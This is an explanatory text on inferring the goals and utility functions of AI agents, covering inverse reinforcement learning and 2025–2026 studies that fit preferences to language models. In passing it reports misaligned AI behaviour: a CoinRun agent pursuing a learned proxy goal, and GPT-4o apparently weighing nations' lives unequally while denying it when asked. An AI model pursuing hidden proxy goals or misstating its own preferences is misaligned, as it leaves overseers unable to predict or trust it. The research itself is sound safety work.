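Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that two environments can be enough to infer a transferable reward if they differ sufficiently. The rewards they consider depend only on the situation and the action, not on the result. They also give a method for choosing which environment to observe next. The observer first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information where the estimate is weakest. In their experiments, other methods needed up to five times as many demonstrations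 to learn a reward that transferred equally well. A robotics laboratory could use the method by changing the weight or friction of the objects that a person handles, which takes little effort compared with collecting more demonstrations.

Their guarantees assume that the observer knows how noisy the agent's choices are and which features of a situation its reward depends on. The second assumption is harder to meet with an AI system. The CoinRun agent's goal was to move right, and an observer who listed only coins and walls as features would have missed this.

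### Wrong assumptions about how the agent chooses

To infer a reward, we have to assume something about how the agent turns rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate call this assumption a behavioural model and ask how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

An observer who assumes softmax choice but gets the temperature wrong still ranks policies correctly. But even a slight mistake about the discount factor, or about how the environment responds to actions, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

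The earlier coding example shows how a large mistake about the discount factor distorts the inferred utility function. An agent with γ = 0 writes varied tests because they earn 5 points and same-answer tests earn 4. It ignores the 10 points its code would earn later if it passed. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.9 would think the agent had given up a guaranteed pass from same-answer tests for a 50% chance of passing and one extra point, and would conclude that it values passing at less than about 2.2 points.

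An observer who is mistaken about an agent's beliefs can also infer the wrong utility function. The pizza drone set its delivery down in traffic because its map was mislabelled. An observer who assumed the map was correct would infer that the drone's utility function favoured leaving pizzas on the highway.

Small errors in measuring behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. Suppose one robot slightly prefers the short route and takes it 51% of the time, while another slightly prefers the long route and takes the short one 49% of the time. They behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that no behavioural model in which choices vary smoothly with the reward can rule out this kind of error. More observations make the error less likely in practice, and it matters least when the agent hardly cares which option it gets. It could still matter if the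 same weak preference decided something important in a new environment.

### Bad planning or different goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we cannot learn an agent's goals and planning mistakes together by looking for the simplest combination that explains its behaviour. They describe an agent as a reward paired with a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes.

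Without further assumptions, any reward fits any policy, because some planner turns the one into the other. For the robot that goes straight to the mail room, three of the possible pairs are:

- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this policy whatever the reward.
- It gets 1 point for each action it actually takes and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the highest immediate reward. This is close to Shah's construction.
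- It loses 1 point for each action it actually takes, and its planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

None of these is a useful account of the robot's goals, so it would be convenient if they were also complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair, and they show that all three are about as simple as any pair can be:

1. Take the simplest pair that produces the policy.
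2. Apply the planner to the reward to get the policy. This adds only a few lines to the program.
3. Build one of the three pairs from the policy, which adds a few more.

They conjecture, from an informal argument, that a realistic account of a person would be longer, because a realistic planner has to specify the size of each of the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

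Their result about opposite goals is firmer. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, we get the same policy from a program of almost the same length. Kasparov might want to win and be very good at it, or he might want to lose and be so bad at losing that he always picks the move that most helps him win. We can't tell these accounts apart by preferring shorter programs or by watching more games. Both conclusions hold only if operations such as "do the opposite" are short in the programming language used, as they are in ordinary languages.

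This ambiguity matters less when the aim is only to predict actions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's complete policy, and every pair of planner and goal that fits that policy predicts the same actions. The pairs can predict different actions if the planner changes and the goal doesn't. In the earlier coding example, an agent that had only failed to look ahead may switch to same-answer tests once it has time to think.

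The ambiguity also matters to anyone acting on the inferred goal, such as an assistant trying to help its user. If the assistant knows nothing about how the user plans, then for any policy it chooses, some reward that fits the user's behaviour would make that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these, but people must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. With an AI system, a modeller can often assume that its instructions set its goal, as in the test where language models had to build the tallest tower they could. That assumption lets the modeller separate skill from motivation, but it is least reliable when the modeller suspects that the system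 has some other goal.

### Predicting an agent whose utility we know

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that we know an agent's beliefs about its environment and infers its utility function. Bellot and colleagues instead assume that we know the agent's utility function but not its beliefs, and that it maximizes expected utility perfectly. They ask what we can infer from its past behaviour about its choices in a new environment.

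The inference also assumes that the agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about each action's effects match the real effects in the environment where we observed it. This assumption is reasonable for a system that learned by trying actions there and seeing the results. We also need data on every action, including those the agent now avoids, so it must have tried those too at some point.

Even with all these assumptions, we may be unable to predict the system's choice. In the medical example from the start, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, but only until a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure.

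The AI might have either of two world-models. Each contains five equally common types of patient, which differ in ways no one can observe, such as general fitness. Types 1 and 4 already have the blood pressure that the drug produces.

| Patient type | Same blood pressure without the drug? | What works without the drug | What works with it, world-model favouring B | What works with it, world-model favouring A |
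|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | No | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | No | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | B only | A only |

The two world-models make the same predictions about everything that happens without the drug, so no past case can distinguish them. They also make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, because the drug doesn't change those patients' blood pressure. Their predictions differ for the other three types, whom nobody has treated at the blood pressure the drug produces. With the drug, one model therefore predicts success rates of 80% for B and 20% for A, and the other predicts 40% for B and 80% for A.

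We can still work out how strongly the AI could favour either treatment. Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap as the difference in expected utility between two actions, as the AI sees it. Each success counts as 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1.

To find the lowest possible gap between B and A, we make the worst assumptions about B and the best about A. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already at the right level, B works for all and A for half, so B gets 0.4 and A gets 0.2. For the other 60%, we suppose that the AI expects B to fail every time and A to work every time:

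lowest gap for B over A = 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

Reversing those assumptions gives:

lowest gap for A over B = 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

Both numbers are negative, so the AI might choose either treatment. If the first had been positive, B would have been better under every possible world-model. We do learn something from the data, since without them both numbers would have been −1. The AI can believe that B is better by up to 0.8, or that A is better by up to 0.4.

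### The condition for ruling out an action

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if we can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one. When the agent is choosing between only two treatments, these definitions are equivalent. When there are many actions, weak predictability can be enough for safety if the action we can rule out is the dangerous one.

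Their first theorem covers changes that fix something at a known value z, as the drug fixes blood pressure. We can rule out an action d* if and only if its best case is worse than the worst case for some other action d. In symbols:

worst case for d = m_d × s_d / (s_d + u_d)

best case for d* = (m_d* × s_d* + u_d*) / (s_d* + u_d*)

All these quantities come from the original environment. Let c be whatever the agent observes before it chooses, such as the patient's age. When the agent takes action d, s_d is the share of cases in which both c and z hold, m_d is the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, and u_d is the share of cases in which z doesn't hold. We can learn nothing about the new situation from the cases in which z doesn't hold, so we count all of them against d and in favour of d*. If the agent observes nothing before choosing, both denominators equal 1, and subtracting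 the second line from the first gives the lowest gap we calculated above.

"Only if" means that no other analysis of the same data could do better under these assumptions. If the condition fails for every pair of actions, each action is best in some world-model that fits the data.

The share of cases in which z already held therefore matters a lot. Suppose B still works for all the patients who already have the right blood pressure and A for half of them, but these patients are now a share q of all patients. B then works for at least q of all patients and A for at most 0.5q + 1 − q, so we can rule out A if q is above two-thirds. In the original example q was 40%, which is too low to rule out A.

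Sometimes we know that something will change but not how, as when a hospital tells the AI only that its new patients' blood pressure follows a different pattern. Bellot and colleagues prove in their third theorem that we then can't rule out any action, whatever data we have. The lowest gap is −1 for every pair of actions, as it would be if we had never observed the AI.

We can predict the AI's behaviour better if we and the AI both know what the new patients look like. Suppose they are older, and 90% of them have the blood pressure in question instead of 40%. When the AI sees a patient with that blood pressure, the lowest gap is at least about −0.55 for B over A, but it could still be −1 for A over B. This method doesn't always find the tightest limits, so the AI may be more predictable than these figures suggest.

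We can learn even less from the data about some of the AI's other beliefs. One common test of fairness compares the result an AI expects for a patient with the result it would expect if the same patient had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that we can never determine from an AI's behaviour whether it believes its decisions pass this test. We can partly infer its beliefs about harm. An AI that prescribes B to everyone in the original setting might believe that none of its patients would have done better on A, or that as many as 40% would have.

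### What makes the predictions more precise

Observing the agent in more environments also helps here, as long as it is grounded in each. Suppose the new patients will take the drug and also follow a fixed diet. Few ordinary patients meet both conditions, but the AI has also learned from a trial that imposed the diet. If 80% of the trial's patients had the right blood pressure, and B worked for all of those patients and A for half of them, then B's worst case is 0.8 and A's best case is 0.6. We can therefore rule out A, although we have never seen the AI treat anyone taking the drug. Bellot and colleagues' second theorem lets us bound each action using whichever environment gives the tightest limit.

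Knowing something about causes also helps us predict the AI's choice. In the medical example, the patient's hidden type affects both blood pressure and the outcome, so patients who naturally have the right blood pressure may differ from those who need the drug to reach it. If we knew that nothing hidden affects both, and the AI believed this too, we could assume that the drug makes the other patients respond like those who already have that blood pressure. B would then work for 100% and A for 50%, so the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that the range also narrows under the weaker assumption that no such hidden cause remains once we account for some characteristic we can measure.

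### What makes them less precise

The limits widen if the AI's beliefs don't quite match reality. Bellot and colleagues let its probabilities for each treatment differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total, and estimated the lowest gaps by sampling beliefs at random. They got −0.55 for B over A and −0.88 for A over B, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 when the beliefs are accurate. Random sampling tends to miss the extremes, and direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9.

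If the AI maximizes utility only approximately, we again need a margin before we can rule out an action. With a margin of 0.1, 73% of patients must already have the right blood pressure before we can rule out A, up from 67%.

A learned proxy goal is harder to work with. Suppose training has left the medical AI with its own standard for what counts as a healthy patient. We know only that when a treatment really works, the AI agrees at least 90% of the time. In B's worst case, the AI counts 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of patients as successes. In A's best case, it counts every patient as a success, because we know nothing about how it judges patients for whom the treatment fails. The lowest possible gap for B over A is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64, and for A over B it is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

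Better agreement of this kind can't rule out an action by itself, because even if the AI recognized every real success, the other treatment's best case would still be 1, and no worst case can beat that. We also need to know how often the AI mistakes failures for successes. Suppose it does so at most 10% of the time. If B works for everyone who already has the right blood pressure and A for half of them, B's worst case is 0.9q and A's best case is 0.55q + 1 − q. We can then rule out A if q is above 74%, compared with 67% for an AI that pursues the intended goal. So a modeller who suspects a proxy goal should look for cases in which the system scores badly by the intended measure but behaves as if it had succeeded, like the CoinRun agent jumping at the wall with the coin behind it.

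## Fitting utility functions to language models

A modeller can ask a language model about its preferences directly, by describing two outcomes and making it choose between them. The outcomes can be anything that fits into a sentence, and asking thousands of questions costs little. A utility function often fits the answers well, but it may predict little beyond the model's answers to similar questions.

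### Forced choices and the Thurstonian fit

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Their method has four steps:

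1. Ask about a pair ten times in each order, and record how often the model picks each outcome.
2. Choose the next pairs to ask about. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the program concentrates on outcomes that seem close in utility and that it has rarely compared.
3. Fit a utility function to the answers.
4. Use that function to predict the model's choices between pairs that played no part in the fit.

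Step 3 uses a method that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a noise level σ. Whenever the system compares two outcomes, its utility for each one varies randomly around the average, following a bell curve, and it picks whichever is higher at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

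Φ turns a distance along the bell curve into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. Suppose a horse has μ = 1 and σ = 0.6, and a kayak has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.8. The averages differ by 0.6 and the combined noise is 1, so the system should pick the horse about 73% of the time.

Many studies use the simpler Bradley–Terry model, which gives each outcome a single score θ and no noise level of its own:

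P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_x − θ_y)))

This is the softmax rule for two options with T = 1. Both models assume that the system has one underlying ranking and treat any contradiction in its answers as noise.

A good fit is not guaranteed, because by the earlier count only about 1 in 9.7 million ways of choosing among ten items matches a ranking. So if a utility function correctly predicts held-out choices, we learn something about how the system answers.

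### What changes as models get larger

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also chose more decisively and more consistently. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with 25% under random choice.

They then tested whether the models valued lotteries as the theory requires. They added lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the list of options, fitted a utility to each, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has −0.6, this lottery should have a utility of 0.2. The average discrepancy shrank as models got larger, both when the lottery stated the probabilities and when the models had to supply them. For example, the utility of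 "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" roughly matched an average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives the spacing between utilities from choices between gambles, whereas a Thurstonian fit infers it from how noisily the system chooses between outcomes. An agent could maximize expected utility perfectly and still fail the lottery test, because the noise in its choices might not depend on utility in the way the fit assumes. A close match is therefore good evidence for the expected-utility model, but a mismatch wouldn't refute it.

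The standard Bellman equation assumes a constant discount factor, which fitted GPT-4o's choices poorly when it chose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. A hyperbolic curve, on which value falls at a high rate at first and a lower rate later, fitted them closely. An agent with such a curve can change its mind just because time passes. For example, if it divides a sum by 1 + 0.2t, where t is the delay in months, it prefers $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. A year later, when the $1,000 is available immediately and the $1,100 is a month away, it prefers the $1,000.

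All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the trend is more useful than any one model's score. Later studies have found equally good fits in newer models.

### Problems with the questions

A language model's choice between two options can depend on which is listed first. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models give the same letter in both orders when they are indifferent between the options. Averaging over the two orders counts these answers as a 50–50 split, which greatly improved the predictions of held-out choices.

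But a preferential gap would produce the same answers. Small changes in the sum could distinguish a gap from indifference, as with the egg and the album. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" as the sum rose from $2,000 to $6,000, it would have a gap, but the sums in the example are too far apart to show this. The decisiveness of larger models is also weak evidence that their preferences are complete, because the question forces them to choose.

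The study's most striking results also depend on several steps of calculation. It reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated this ratio rather than asking GPT-4o to make the trade. They estimated the utility of saving various numbers of people from each country, fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b, and found the numbers of lives at which the curves for different countries gave equal utility. Small differences in utility become large ratios of lives on such curves. If a is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 means ten lives for one, while half that difference means about three for one. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model, asked outright, may deny valuing one country's people more than another's.

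A more basic worry is that a language model can't paddle a kayak or drive a car, so it's unclear what it would mean for the model to want either. The fitted utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were at least stable, correlating strongly across seven languages, different option labels, deliberate typing errors and long stretches of unrelated software text. The answers therefore don't depend on superficial wording, but the models may still not care about the outcomes.

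### Testing the axioms directly

Several studies in 2026 checked particular axioms instead of fitting one utility function to everything. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. For example, option A might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and option B 12% and 20%.

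They assumed a quadratic utility function, which reduces a model's attitude to risk to a single number. In a common version, λ measures risk aversion, and the utility of an investment is its return minus λ/2 times the square of its standard deviation:

U(A) = 0.05 − 0.005λ

U(B) = 0.12 − 0.02λ

The two are equal when λ is about 4.7, so a more risk-averse model should choose A. Once we know λ, we can predict the model's choice from any other menu of this kind.

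With open models, Buchanan and Foster could read utilities from the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next word. At a temperature of 1, if the logit for "A" is 2 higher than the logit for "B", the model will choose A 88% of the time. For closed models, they estimated the same quantities from repeated answers.

The models did almost perfectly on three of the six tests. They ranked investments transitively, preferred higher returns and lower risk, and responded smoothly to small changes. They did worst on two tests of whether irrelevant details affect a choice. Moving an option elsewhere on the menu could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. The order of preference stayed fairly stable, so these flaws changed the models' choices mainly when two options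 were close in value.

The completeness test measures something narrower than the completeness axiom. A model passes if it puts nearly all its probability on the permitted answers. This shows that the model will answer the question, but a model with many preferential gaps could also pass.

All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were averse to risk, some much more than others. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found almost no risk aversion in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when it could reason before answering. The model switched from the safe option to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout became larger. The two studies used different tasks, but Buchanan and Foster also required an immediate one-word answer. A utility function fitted to quick answers may therefore mispredict how the same model behaves when it reasons.

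Tak and colleagues also tested several families of models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned first obeyed the axioms consistently more often than those that didn't. Even with reasoning, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a bet with known 50–50 odds to one with unknown odds. That choice alone breaks no axiom, because the model may have expected the unknown odds to be bad. Showing a violation requires a second bet, as with the urn of red, black and yellow balls.

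Qwen3-4B's attitude to risk was also easy to change. When the prompt told it to act as if it were mildly afraid, it never gambled, however good the odds. Buchanan and Foster made a more lasting change by fine-tuning an open model to a chosen level of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched that level. A modeller therefore has to measure the system again after further training, and with the prompt that will be used in deployment.

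### Moral rankings that depend on the order of the question

The fits look much less stable when the choices are moral. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama pairs of short stories. Each story described a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness, and the model had to choose the worse violation. The researchers used six sets of stories at different levels of severity and presented each set in two orders, which produced 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't need to repeat questions.

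They applied three tests:

| Test | Sets of choices that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more likely answer for every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking predicts every answer with at least 90% probability | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings produces the exact probabilities | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets passing the first test and 6 passing the second. Wasson and colleagues reasonably see weak and unstable structure in these results, but the first row is still far better than chance. If a coin toss settled each of the 21 pairs among the seven principles, only about 1 set in 416 would match a ranking.

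The effect of presentation order is more damaging. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. In one of Grok's sets, the principle it had treated as the most serious to violate became the second least serious. Mazeika and colleagues would average the two orders and treat the disagreement as indifference. But an assistant giving advice answers a question presented in one order, and a modeller who has only the average can't predict that answer.

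Averaging can even create a ranking that the system never used. Here is an invented example with two sets of choices:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 40% | None (a cycle) |
| Second set | 40% | 90% | 90% | B, A, C |
| Average | 65% | 75% | 65% | A, B, C |

In the study, four of the five models had a consistent ranking after averaging, and those four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from their separate sets.

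### One ranking or several

A system might contradict itself because it has several rankings and switches between them from one answer to the next. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven open models. In each of four tasks, each model compared every pair from a list of 50 items. Two tasks had correct answers, asking which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The others asked which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit.

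Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking plus noise could explain the answers. If a system favours A over B and B over C, and the noise is independent and the same for every item, the gap between A and C is larger than either of the other two gaps. The system should then choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B, and at least as often as it chooses B over C. All seven models broke this rule by more than chance would explain in nearly every task, even when the researchers compared only answers to the same wording in the same order.

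This doesn't quite refute Thurstonian fits like that of Mazeika and colleagues, which allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and noise levels of 0.3, 0.4 and 2. The system then chooses A over B 84% of the time but A over C only 69% of the time, because the utility of C varies so much. These choices break the rule even though the average utilities give a single ranking.

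Unequal noise can't explain a cycle, however, because in a Thurstonian fit the outcome with the higher average utility is always preferred more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found cycles. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Several rankings can produce a cycle even if each is perfectly consistent. Suppose a system has three rankings and is equally likely to use any of them for a given answer:

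| Ranking | Chooses A over B? | Chooses B over C? | Chooses C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overall | 2 times in 3 | 2 times in 3 | 2 times in 3 |

The result is a cycle like the one in the company board example, with rankings in place of directors, where each option is preferred to the next by two to one. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C equal scores, so it predicts that each option in a pair is chosen 50% of the time, when the preferred one is actually chosen 67% of the time.

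Such mixtures can't explain every pattern of choices. No ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these three choices. Under any mixture, the probabilities of the three choices therefore add up to at most 2. If a system made each choice 75% of the time, the probabilities would add up to 2.25, and no mixture could account for its behaviour.

Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, each with its own share of the answers and its own chance of a random guess. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking accounts for all the answers and 2 if two rankings share them equally.

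| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

An asterisk marks an unreliable estimate, where the fitting procedure did not converge. One ranking was enough, or very nearly enough, in 9 of the 28 cases. These include three of the four tasks for each of the Gemma models, though not the same three.

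The mixture usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking. It helped most with half-lives and moral dilemmas, and little or not at all with jokes and city populations.

Even so, the evidence that one ranking isn't enough is stronger than the evidence for a mixture. OLMo's answers about half-lives broke the single-ranking rule by one of the wider margins in the study, yet fitting the mixture model to them produced only one ranking, so something else must explain the inconsistency. Wasson and colleagues' third test was for this kind of mixture, and only 13 of their 60 sets passed. The studies aren't directly comparable, since Wasson and colleagues required an exact match, while Chawla and colleagues required only better predictions and pooled answers to several wordings.

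Several rankings from one model don't necessarily mean it has several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked 50 cities by population, it placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. This question has a correct answer, so the inconsistency came from factual errors. Such errors could also cause some of the inconsistency in the moral task.

These results are compatible with the high accuracy of single-ranking fits. A fit scores well on held-out choices if it predicts which option the model picks more often, even if its estimate of how often is badly wrong. Lists that contain items as different as kayaks and asteroid impacts also include many easy comparisons. One ranking is enough to predict the likelier answer to an easy question, but estimating how often a system will give the other answer may take more than a single ranking.

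### Offering a model what it prefers

If a fitted utility function describes a model's preferences, it should predict more than answers to forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so 36.6% of the time.

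In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, do better work when success would bring about something they prefer. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%.

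Part of that accuracy comes from choices between saving different numbers of lives, which were common and easy to predict because the models almost always preferred to save more. But the fits also predicted 92.1% of choices between policies, which involved no numbers to compare.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of entries, one prompt used an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other used one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without being told the outcomes.

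The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Zhou and Ackerman ran the same kind of contest with other changes to the prompt:

| Entry tested | Compared with | Wins | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
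| Preferred outcome | Ordinary prompt | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Request for maximum effort | Ordinary prompt | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" | "You are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The ordinary prompt included a promise of funding for health care at a children's hospital. A plain request for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement.

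Larger differences in utility didn't reliably help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. The models solved 57.7% of a set of programming problems when offered an outcome they preferred, 59.5% when offered one they ranked low, and 57.3% when offered nothing.

*When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which Zhou and Ackerman also discuss, found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their pattern of refusals, but its results on task performance were mixed or null. Together with the museum question, this suggests that fitted utilities predict what a model will recommend or decline better than how well it will perform a task.

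### What the null result could mean

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices don't reveal the kind of desires that motivate people, so an alarming preference found this way isn't necessarily a safety concern. A modeller should consider several other explanations before accepting this conclusion.

An agent could want both outcomes and try equally hard for each. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. An expected-utility maximizer should make that effort whenever:

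0.2 × (U(outcome) − U(no outcome)) > cost of the effort

The difference in utility between the two promised outcomes doesn't appear in this formula. If the agent loses no utility by making an effort, it should do its best whether it would save one life or a thousand, and the main comparison would show no difference. But such an agent couldn't try harder when asked, and it would work harder for a good outcome than for none. The models improved a great deal when asked, and a promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than no promise. This explanation therefore works only if the models didn't realize that extra effort would help them win.

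The models may also not have believed the promise. A language model has good reason to doubt that a sponsor will save 60 giraffes if its essay wins. Zhou and Ackerman can point out that the models did worse work when harmful outcomes were promised in the same way, so they weren't ignoring the promise. This is only a partial answer, because safety training could teach a model to do poor work whenever a prompt mentions something terrible, whether or not it believes the prompt.

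The layout of the prompts may also have mattered. The promise came before the task, the model was then told to focus solely on the topic, and the request for effort came last. An obedient model might have ignored the promise as irrelevant and followed the request. Researchers could check this by moving the promise to the end or by dropping the instruction to focus.

Obedience might explain the result even if the models do have preferences. Developers train them to do good work for anyone who asks, so a well-trained assistant shouldn't write a worse translation because it dislikes the client's cause. It might still act on its preferences when it has to choose between options, as it does when it gives advice about donations.

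The study could also have missed a small effect. The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, and the confidence interval includes true rates of up to 53.6%. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest difference in utility, the preferred side won 57.3%, though its win rate did not rise steadily as the difference grew. Perhaps the policies at the very bottom of a model's ranking made its writing slightly worse, as the harmful outcomes did. The study also left out the strongest models available because of their cost.

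Under each of these explanations, the simple prediction that a model will work harder for what it says it prefers still fails. For these seven models and tasks, whether the prompt asked for effort would have predicted the quality of the work much better than the utilities did, even though the utilities were 94.4% accurate.
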